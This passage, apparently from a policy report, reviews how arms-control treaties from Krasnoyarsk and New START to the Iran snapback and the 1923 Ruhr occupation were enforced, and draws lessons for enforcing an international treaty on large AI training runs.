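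The two governments reviewed the ABM Treaty at Geneva that August. The American delegation had instructions, also published by the U.S. State Department, to reject two compromises. One would have traded Krasnoyarsk for American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, and the other would have removed only the equipment from the Krasnoyarsk buildings. The talks failed. The United States then announced that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, and again raised the possibility of declaring a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

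The Soviet government gave way the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the station was an "open violation" of the treaty. It also reported that he said dismantling the station would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to an agreement on strategic arms, and give Moscow the right to demand a clear answer about the American radars in Greenland and England.

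The Soviet Union agreed to return to compliance six years after the discovery, and the unfinished radar never went into service. The United States got this result without suspending the treaty. It threatened to suspend it, but its refusal to conclude a new agreement that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted was probably more effective. No law obliged it to sign one, so this was retorsion. The outcome also depended on a reforming Soviet leadership that was willing to admit a mistake. Because the radar took years to build, there was time for that change of attitude, but a two-week training run would not allow enough time.

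### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles under the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a new cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own.

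In December 2018 the U.S. State Department (2018) declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the United States gave Russia sixty days to comply. The White House said nearly six years of diplomacy and more than thirty meetings had failed. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal.

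Russia suspended the treaty in return. The American Society of International Law recorded Russia's argument that the United States had been in breach since 1999, when it began testing armed drones that Moscow said were equivalent to banned cruise missiles. No court or treaty body ruled on either accusation.

Russia did not return to compliance. When the treaty ended in August 2019, the American secretary of state said Russia had deployed "multiple battalions" of the missile, and Russia still denied breaking the rules, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 31*. Later that month the United States tested a land-based cruise missile of the kind the treaty had banned.

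The suspension followed Article 60 closely, but it gave Russia little reason to change course. The American government wanted to be free of a limit that Russia was ignoring, and it succeeded. But the suspension also freed Russia to openly deploy weapons it had previously denied having.

### New START

The United States responded with more restraint to Russia's violations of New START. This treaty, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026) reports that the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over the treaty's lifetime and inspected each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases.

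Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic, and Russia then refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American policy towards Russia and the war in Ukraine. Russia said it would still keep to the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and maintained that the treaty remained in force and that Russia was continuing to violate it.

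The United States withheld information, though it could have declared a material breach and stopped counting its warheads. In March 2023 it stopped the twice-yearly exchange of data, and from 1 June it also stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its weapons, allowing inspections on its territory and sharing data from missile test flights. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reported that it continued to observe the warhead limits and still notified Russia of ballistic missile launches under a separate agreement.

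The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) presented these steps as lawful countermeasures. In a related statement, the department (2023) described them in terms that closely match the Commission's conditions. It called them proportionate and reversible, and said that it had notified Russia in advance and would resume full implementation if Russia did.

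The American measures did not bring Russia back into compliance. American officials met their Russian counterparts shortly before the June measures took effect, and Russia refused to change course. It had already given up American data and inspections when it suspended its participation, so formally losing them did it little further harm. Russia never resumed inspections, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

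Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, but Donald Trump made no formal reply, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump said that he wanted a better treaty, and his government wanted China to take part. Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When those six months ended, a source told Kommersant that the two governments were not talking about the subject at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026), Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks,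 though this is much less than a limit on warheads.

The restraint had some value. For nearly three years, the United States kept a legal limit in force that a full suspension would have ended, and Russia said it was observing the same limit. But American officials could no longer properly check Russia's claim, and the countermeasures did not restore their access.

### The problem with answering in kind

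The most obvious response to a violation is to stop honouring the rule the other side has broken. In arms control, this can protect the responding state. If Russia deploys a forbidden missile, an American missile of the same type may deter Russia from using it, and the American missile stays in its launcher until someone fires it.

Answering a violation of an AI treaty in kind would mean resuming the forbidden development. In the test case, the United States would start its own large training run to match the Chinese one. If the parties were right about the danger, the American run would add a second source of danger without removing the first. China might not believe the threat to suspend, because carrying it out could harm Americans as much as anyone.

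Under the law of countermeasures, a response is easier to defend as proportionate if it suspends the same obligation that was violated, or a closely related one. This favours matching the violation, but countermeasures should also be reversible. If the United States responded to China's prohibited training by training a similar model, it could stop when China did and even delete the model, but its researchers would still know how they had built it. Deleting the model would also achieve little if somebody had copied it.

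How serious the problem is depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Developers had passed the MIRI draft's limit before the draft appeared. An American training run slightly above that limit would probably not be catastrophic, and it might recover a commercial or military advantage that China had gained by cheating. Matching a violation is much more dangerous near the point where superintelligence becomes possible. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, and each side would have a reason to go a little further than the other.

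A more cautious treaty could keep its limits in force after a violation and let the other parties suspend everything else. Similarly, the Vienna Convention bars a state from suspending a humanitarian treaty's protections against reprisals when an enemy breaks them, because suspension would harm the people they protect. The same reasoning arguably applies to an AI limit that protects everyone, including the responding state's own population. Article 60 of the Convention allows such a clause, because its rules do not override a treaty's own provisions on breach.

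New START shows how a partial suspension would work. If China violated an AI agreement, the United States could stop reporting its training runs to China, keep Chinese inspectors out of its data centres, and end China's access to shared safety research or to jointly approved AI systems, while still keeping its own training below the limit. The United States could reverse all of these steps within days.

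Withholding benefits is the safer part of that package, because it penalizes the violator without making anyone's AI development harder to monitor. But the treaty would have to include, from the start, benefits that its parties would not want to lose.

Withholding data and inspections is riskier under an AI agreement than it was for nuclear weapons, because satellites cannot see what a data centre is computing. After nuclear inspections ended, American and Russian satellites could still count missile silos and bombers. If the United States and China barred each other's inspectors, China could not know whether the United States was still observing the limit, and might speed up its own run in case it was not. The United States could reduce this risk by letting Chinese inspectors continue to confirm that no American run exceeded the limit, while withholding information about runs below it.

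## How have nuclear non-proliferation rules been enforced?

The disputes over Krasnoyarsk, the INF Treaty and New START were all between two nuclear powers of roughly equal strength. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has about 190 parties, most of them much weaker than the governments that would punish them. It gives no party a special right to act against a violator. Other states have enforced it through inspections and the UN Security Council, with results that depended largely on whether the Council's permanent members agreed.

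The treaty lets the five parties that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, while all the others promise never to acquire any. None of the eleven articles in the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets a penalty for breaking that promise. A party that catches another cheating has only the general remedies, and suspending the treaty would spread the weapons it is meant to contain.

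The closest thing to an enforcement rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to suppliers. Article III bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless inspectors can monitor the material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The rule therefore makes cheating slower and more expensive, but it does nothing about a state that already has what it needs.

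### From an inspection to the Security Council

Each non-nuclear-weapon party must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps the material. Inspectors measure and sample the material, check the operators' records, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If the figures don't match, or a swab picks up uranium at an undeclared site, the inspectors ask for an explanation. The agency can also request a special inspection of a place the state never declared.

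Under Article XII.C of the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds a violation, it must call on the state to correct it and report the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

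The Board can also report a state to the Council without proving that it diverted material to a weapon, because the standard safeguards agreement allows a report when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred. The Arms Control Association notes that the Board's September 2005 resolution on Iran combined a finding of non-compliance with a statement that Iran's conduct raised questions within the Council's competence. A government therefore can't avoid being reported just by obstructing inspectors so that nothing can be proved. MIRI's Article XII is more lenient, because a refused inspection does not trigger it.

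The duty to report has no deadline, and the Board has sometimes delayed. It found Iranian violations in September 2005 but did not report them to the UN Security Council until February 2006. On 12 June 2025 it again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to Reuters. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, without waiting for the Council. The Board did not approve a report to the Council until 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

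The Board can also decline to make a finding of non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but took no further action. Critics suspected that it had treated South Korea more gently than it would have treated Iran because South Korea was an American ally.

### What the Board has found

The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance in the history of IAEA safeguards, each in a different country. The table has a seventh row for the 2025 finding, which concerned Iran, already one of the six.

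| Country | Date of finding | What the Board found | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | A secret uranium enrichment programme | The Security Council, which had already ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War, condemned the violation | Inspectors dismantled the programme during the 1990s |
| Romania | June 1992 | Secret separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, under Nicolae Ceaușescu | Report to the Council for information only | No penalty; the new government had itself asked for the inspection |
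| North Korea | April 1993, and again in February 2003 | Refusal to let inspectors check for undeclared plutonium; later, the expulsion of all inspectors | A Council appeal in 1993, no action in 2003, sanctions from 2006 | Withdrawal from the treaty and six nuclear tests |
| Libya | March 2004 | Undeclared enrichment work | Report to the Council for information, with praise for Libya's cooperation | Libya had already agreed to give up its programme |
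| Iran | September 2005 | Many years of undeclared nuclear work | UN sanctions from December 2006 | The 2015 nuclear deal |
| Syria | June 2011 | An undeclared reactor, which Israel had destroyed in 2007 | Report to the Council, which took no action | Syria denied that the building was a reactor and faced no UN penalty |
| Iran | June 2025 | Failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | Report to the Council in September 2026 | The Council is divided and inspectors have no access to the bombed sites |

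In the cases that ended well, the government had usually stopped resisting before the Board acted. Iraq had just lost a war, Romania had overthrown its dictator, and Libya had agreed to disarm. The 2005 finding on Iran is the main exception. Russia and China supported the report to the Council in February 2006 and then voted for sanctions. In 2015, Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. In 2025 and 2026, Russia and China voted against Western governments on the Board.

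Only six countries have been identified in more than half a century, probably in part because most parties have kept their promise, but the number also depends on what inspectors were able to find. They visited Iraq throughout the 1980s, yet its enrichment programme was discovered only after the country's defeat, even though part of it was at a research centre where they were checking declared material. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol giving inspectors wider access, but each state may choose whether to accept it.

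### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the IAEA's chemical analysis from the first inspections suggested that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites that might hold evidence of this. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

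Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and state what the events are. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), the NPT's drafters took the wording from the 1963 test-ban treaty and added the requirements to notify the Council and give reasons. These additions give the Council time to react, but they don't let it forbid the withdrawal, because the withdrawing state judges its own interests.

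The Board reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

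On 10 January 2003, North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this time with immediate effect. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records its argument that it had used up almost all of its notice period in 1993 and owed no further notice. In February, the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council for a second time. The Council discussed the matter but took no action, partly because China preferred talks.

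North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, thirteen years after the IAEA Board first reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions five days after the test. North Korea carried out five more tests between 2009 and 2017, and the Council tightened the sanctions until they banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and capped the country's oil imports. Russia and China voted for every round of sanctions. The sanctions made the programme more expensive, but North Korea kept its weapons and continued to build more.

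Even these sanctions later lost much of their supervision. In 2009 the Council created a panel of experts to investigate evasion, but the panel's mandate needed renewing every year, and Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024. Britain has accused Russia of using North Korean ballistic missiles in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), so the experts would have been reporting on Russia's own conduct. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team later in 2024, without UN authority.

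The sanctions survived because they had no end date. Russia would have needed a Council vote to remove them, which the United States could have vetoed. The panel did have an end date, so Russia could end it by blocking its renewal. A veto lets one permanent member preserve whatever outcome applies when the Council fails to agree, and the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal deliberately used this.

### How the snapback got around the veto

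The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, as the deal was called, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the UN sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* dealt with this through a mechanism known as the snapback, which restored the old sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. It worked as follows:

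1. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. It needed no IAEA finding and no other government's consent.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member had submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the notifying state told the Council during those 30 days that the issue was resolved, the process ended and the relief continued.
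4. If the state did not do so, and the Council failed to adopt the resolution, the provisions of six earlier resolutions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Russia could veto the resolution in the second step, but a veto would only have helped bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and the United States could also veto it, so any one of them could start the process and guarantee alone that the sanctions returned. Germany could start the process but had no veto, so it would have needed an ally to veto the resolution or fewer than nine Council members to vote for it.

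The negotiators also limited the snapback. It could not retroactively penalise business that had complied with the deal. The whole arrangement was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption, unless the sanctions had returned by then. The Council also declared that the deal set no precedent for other states or for international law. Drafters of an AI treaty could still copy the snapback, but could not claim that states had accepted it as a general rule.

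The resolution did not settle whether a state that had abandoned the deal could still use the snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use the snapback in 2020. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal could not change this. Nearly all the other Council members disagreed, and the sanctions did not return. An AI treaty with a similar clause would need to specify whether a party that has stopped complying can still trigger it.

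### August and September 2025

France, Germany and Britain notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. France said Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal and restricted the inspectors, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The three governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations.

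South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required resolution on 8 September but delayed the vote while talks continued, according to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council. The next day, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on renewed inspections. This was a real concession, but the Europeans thought it fell short. France complained that Iran still would not disclose the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

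On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief won four votes, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria. Nine countries voted against it and two abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

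Iran denied any breach and called the restored sanctions "null and void". China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018, which had deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised. Russia argued that the three European governments were "chronic violators" of the deal and could not invoke it. Its ambassador said there had been no snapback and never would be.

Britain answered that the resolution required only a participant's notification. Its argument fits the wording better, because the resolution refers only to what the notifying state "believes" and does not require that state to have kept its own promises. But Iran had a legitimate grievance, since it had accepted limits in exchange for trade that largely disappeared after 2018. The snapback gave Iran no comparable remedy against the United States.

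### A year of disputed sanctions

The restored measures include an arms embargo, a freeze on Iranian assets abroad and restrictions on Iran's missile programme. The European Union and Britain reimposed their own sanctions within days. Russia and China refused to accept that the UN measures existed, and said in a joint statement in March 2026 that the Council could not re-establish the committee responsible for them, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports.

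The UN Secretariat had already restored the committee's website and its list of sanctioned people and companies, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. But the committee did not meet once in the following year, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported in September 2026. Council members could not agree on a chair, and Russia and China rejected all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel, according to The National. On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it.

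On 1 October, Britain confirmed in the FCDO's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the panel would no longer operate, but maintained that the sanctions still bound every UN member. The United States wanted a new monitoring body outside the Security Council, modelled on the team that monitors sanctions on North Korea. According to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026), the United States also alleged that Russia had transferred arms to Iran in late 2025, which the restored embargo would forbid.

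It is unclear how widely states are applying the sanctions, because the expert panel that would have investigated never began work. Governments that wanted the sanctions have applied them, while two of Iran's most important partners openly deny that they exist. Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel, and by that standard it failed.

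The snapback has not brought Iran back into compliance either. The IAEA estimates that before the June 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. In September 2026 the agency's director general said inspectors had done no checks on the ground in Iran for more than six months, according to Infobae's *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento* (2026).

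Some 130 Iranian lawmakers have called for Iran to withdraw from the NPT under Article X, saying that inspections helped its enemies choose their targets, according to the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. In November the foreign ministry said that Iran had not decided to leave, according to the Russian magazine Profil. Sanctions are only one influence on Iran's behaviour here, and two wars have probably mattered more.

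### The snapback as a model for an AI treaty

The snapback gave France, Germany and Britain the right to demand a penalty, but not the power to carry it out. They could not choose the penalty, which the UN Security Council had written years earlier, or use the snapback to justify an attack. A mistaken snapback would cost the target money and the Council could reverse it, whereas a mistaken attack under Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement could destroy a data centre.

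The trigger worked almost exactly as its designers intended. The failures came later, where the sanctions needed further agreement. The committee needed a chair and the panel needed members, and Russia and China could block both. Security Council Report had relayed analysts' warnings about this before the sanctions returned. An AI treaty could avoid some of the problem by making its monitoring panel permanent, with its own budget and an appointment process that no single state can block, though this would not make an unwilling government enforce the penalties.

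The UN Security Council had already sanctioned Iran when the nuclear deal was made, so the negotiators could suspend the sanctions and threaten to restore them. An AI agreement between the United States and China would start with no such sanctions to restore. The closest equivalent would be a benefit that needs regular renewal, such as access to chips and chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The supplier countries would cut off a party accused of cheating unless a treaty body voted within a fixed time to let sales continue.

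In the test case, the United States could start this process over the building in western China, and China could not block it. But China could do the same to the United States, perhaps on weak evidence or in retaliation. A trigger based only on one party's belief is risky when both parties have it and depend on the same suppliers. Requiring an inspectors' report first would make abuse harder, but it would also let a party delay the penalty by keeping inspectors out. The NPT system addresses this by letting inspectors report that they cannot verify compliance, and an AI treaty could make such a report enough to start the thirty-day period. Even then, thirty days would be too slow for the hidden run.

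### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advocates of AI limits often cite the nuclear regime because both technologies depend on physical things that are hard to obtain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which uses nuclear non-proliferation as one of its models, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop large training runs by controlling chips from the factory to the data centre. An AI treaty could copy the NPT's rule for suppliers by forbidding chip sales to any country that refuses monitoring.

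The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes very little from year to year, whereas any fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit based on tests of what models can do. Violators would have a reason to challenge each revision. Uranium also leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, and the latest finding against Iran is based on such traces. A training run leaves nothing comparable outside the computers involved. Inspectors can deprive a state of enriched uranium by removing it, but seizing a chip cluster achieves little once someone has copied the finished model elsewhere.

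Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because hardware that blocks training above a set limit would prevent some violations without a council vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such hardware, along with expiring licences like those MIRI considered. They concede that not all of the mechanisms are ready, especially those that require changes to hardware.

The nuclear regime also had an inspectorate from the beginning. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was already inspecting reactors when the NPT came into force in 1970. No international body has a comparable right to enter AI data centres, so an AI treaty would have to create an inspectorate while training methods were changing quickly. The IAEA's experience suggests that making one effective would take time, since the agency was more than thirty years old when it missed Iraq's enrichment programme. Even with its long experience,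 it has also lost access to Iran.

The most important difference between the NPT and the MIRI draft is who has to accept the limits. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and obliges them only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The same five hold vetoes in the Security Council. The Iranian lawmakers who want to leave the treaty complain of "structural discrimination", and many governments with more moderate views share that complaint. The MIRI draft would put the same training limits on the United States and China as on everyone else, which is fairer and might make other countries more willing to accept inspections.

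The strongest members of an AI treaty would also have to enforce its limits against each other, which the NPT has never required. The five nuclear-weapon states have sometimes acted together against a weaker country, as they did over Iran from 2006 to 2010 and over North Korea until 2017. A coalition led by the United States and China might do the same to a smaller country with a hidden chip cluster. If the cluster belonged to China or the United States, the closer precedents would be the INF Treaty and New START, under which neither side could appeal to a stronger power.

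## What happened when treaties gave one party an express right to act?

A treaty can also give the parties themselves the right to respond to a violation, as several did in the twentieth century. France relied on such a right when it occupied Germany's Ruhr valley in 1923, and Turkey did when it invaded Cyprus in 1974. Britain and France had a right to act against German troops in the Rhineland in 1936 but did not use it. Two naval treaties of the 1930s gave their parties the milder right to build more or larger warships if another country did.

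### The Ruhr, 1923

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) required Germany to pay for the damage it had done in the First World War, partly in money and partly in goods such as coal and timber. A Reparation Commission of Allied governments supervised the payments. Paragraph 17 of the reparation rules, reproduced with notes in the Office of the Historian's *Annex II (1 to 23)*, required the Commission to notify the "interested Powers" of any default and allowed it to recommend a response.

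Paragraph 18 gave the Allies the right to respond to a voluntary default with economic and financial prohibitions and reprisals, and "such other measures as the respective Governments may determine to be necessary". Germany agreed "not to regard as acts of war" anything the Allies did under this paragraph.

The no-retaliation promise in the MIRI draft is very similar to Germany's, but it also rules out reprisals. The parties to the draft would make the promise to one another by choice, whereas Germany signed under the threat of renewed war.

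By mid-December 1922 Germany had delivered 35,000 of the 55,000 cubic metres of sawn timber that France had ordered for the year, and 65,000 of 200,000 telegraph poles. On 26 December the Commission's four voting members (France, Britain, Italy and Belgium) agreed unanimously that Germany had fallen short. They then voted three to one, with Britain against, that the shortfall was a default. They had also decided that "default" in paragraph 17 meant the same as "voluntary default" in paragraph 18, so the vote made measures against Germany possible. On 9 January 1923 the Commission recorded a second default, on coal. Two days later French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel production, and Italy sent some engineers.

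Britain objected that France could not act without British agreement. The dispute was over the meaning of the words "the respective Governments". Sir John Bradbury, the British delegate, said that only the Commission could interpret paragraph 18, and only unanimously. Louis Barthou, the Commission's French chairman, said it had no authority to interpret the paragraph. The Commission never settled the point.

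In *The Legality of the Occupation of the Ruhr*, the Cambridge lawyer Arnold McNair took the British side. He considered which governments the treaty meant by the "respective" ones. If it meant all twenty-six Allied and Associated Powers, then Bolivia, Haiti and Peru would have had a say, although Germany owed them no reparation. McNair thought the phrase more likely meant the "interested Powers" that the Commission had notified, namely Britain, France, Italy and Belgium. The treaty did not let these four decide by majority, so all of them had to agree, and Britain had not.

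McNair also cited Romania, which occupied Hungarian territory in August 1919 and took Hungarian assets as reparation. The Allied Supreme Council reprimanded Romania for acting on its own, in a note signed by the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau.

France had a reasonable answer on the wording. "Respective" normally means each one's own, so the paragraph can easily be read as letting each government choose its own measures. McNair's reading would have let any one of the four creditors block the other three from acting against Germany. Raymond Poincaré, the French prime minister in 1923, argued that the drafters could not have found a broader phrase than "such other measures".

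In a note of August 1923, Britain also denied that "measures" included military occupation and offered to take the question to arbitration at The Hague, according to a cable in the newspaper archive Papers Past. Britain's position was somewhat awkward because it had earlier joined France in occupying Düsseldorf and two nearby towns. It explained in the note that the Allies had made that decision jointly and had not relied on the reparation clauses. According to The Spectator (1923), the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, said the government's own law officers had advised that the Ruhr occupation was illegal. France replied that the treaty fully justified the occupation, as Papers Past's *Ruhr Occupation* reported, and no court ever ruled on the question.

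Germany kept its promise in the narrow sense that it did not go to war, which it could hardly have done with an army the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men. But it stopped deliveries to France and Belgium and supported workers who went on strike against the occupiers. According to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, the net yield was increasingly disappointing, and the Italians withdrew once a long occupation looked inevitable. The Office of the Historian puts the total at about 504 million gold marks in seizures and 424 million in cash, compared with the fixed two billion a year that Germany's 1921 payment schedule had called for. The German government gave up its resistance in September 1923, by which time its currency was almost worthless.

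A no-retaliation promise in an AI treaty could fail in a similar way. After an American attack on the building in western China, the Chinese government might refrain from striking back but stop cooperating with inspectors everywhere else, and deny that this was a reprisal. The United States would then have disabled one cluster but lost inspections of the others.

Paragraph 18 also had no rule for when the measures had to end. France and Belgium said they would leave only as Germany paid, and the British note warned that on those terms the occupation could last for decades. The MIRI draft is better here because it lists the conditions that end an attack and requires the attacker to publish its demands.

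The Allies changed the procedure in August 1924, when they adopted the Dawes Plan, a new scheme for reparations. Under the *Inter-Allied Agreement, signed at London, August 30, 1924* (Office of the Historian, 1924), any member of the Commission who had taken part in a majority vote on default could appeal within eight days to three independent arbitrators, with an American presiding. The Allies could impose sanctions only after a default was established this way, and had to "confer at once" on which sanctions to impose. If they disagreed about these rules, the dispute would go to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

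The agreement left open whether one government could act alone if the conference failed. But France could no longer rely on a disputed vote by a panel of creditors, and it had accepted a court that could rule on its conduct. It gave up this much freedom only nineteen months after sending in its troops, which suggests that acting without Britain had hurt it considerably.

### The Rhineland, 1936

Articles 42 and 43 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications in the Rhineland, which covered German territory west of the Rhine and a strip fifty kilometres wide to the east of it. Germany accepted this rule again in the Locarno Treaty of October 1925. In that treaty, Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack one another, and Britain and Italy joined them in guaranteeing the arrangement. Locarno is a better comparison than Versailles for an AI agreement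 that states would join voluntarily, because Germany negotiated Locarno rather than accepting it as a defeated enemy.

The *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* (1925), published by the Office of the Historian, provided two procedures. Normally, a party that alleged a breach would take it to the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. Once the Council confirmed the breach, every other party had to help the victim immediately.

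If the breach was flagrant, the parties did not have to wait for the Council. Each had to help as soon as it had satisfied itself that the breach was "an unprovoked act of aggression" and that the massing of troops in the Rhineland made immediate action necessary. On the same conditions, France could use force against Germany in self-defence despite its promise not to attack. The Council would review the matter afterwards, and the parties promised to follow its recommendations if all its members except those fighting agreed. Article XII of the MIRI draft also lets parties act before review, but does not require them to.

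On 7 March 1936, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland and declared that Locarno no longer bound Germany. He claimed that France had already broken it by allying with the Soviet Union. The League Council found on 19 March that Germany had violated the treaty. By then both procedures were arguably available, and the ordinary one required the other parties to help France and Belgium. They instead tried to negotiate a new agreement with Germany, but failed.

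One reason was the wording. German soldiers had marched into German towns, where crowds welcomed them, and this was hard to describe as aggression against France. The British had worried about this situation during the 1925 negotiations and tried to limit their duty to fight to cases of actual attack or invasion, so that German troops in the Rhineland would not be enough by themselves to bring Britain into a war.

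The politics mattered more. France had a caretaker government and an election due within weeks. Its generals said a serious response would require mobilisation, and they greatly overestimated the German force by counting police and paramilitaries as soldiers. Britain would not support military action, and many Britons thought Germany was entitled to put troops on its own land. After the Ruhr, French leaders had good reason to avoid acting without Britain again. Italy was under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia and had no wish to help. Hitler also offered new non-aggression pacts on the day his troops marched, which gave reluctant governments a reason to talk.

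Hitler reportedly said later that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched. Historians disagree about whether they would have. If they would have, France had enough military strength as well as the legal right to enforce the treaty, but was unwilling to risk a war.

A violator of an AI treaty could use the same tactics. If China ran a training project slightly above the limit, announced it openly and offered new talks the same day, the United States would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed country over a small violation. Article XII requires only credible evidence of forbidden work, so it would remove the legal argument about aggression. But the military risk would be far greater than the one France faced in 1936.

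Germany kept its army out of the Rhineland for the ten years before Locarno failed, and the treaty may have helped deter it. But the army might have stayed out anyway, because Allied troops occupied part of the region until 1930 and Germany was only beginning to rearm on a large scale when Hitler took power in 1933.

### Cyprus, 1974

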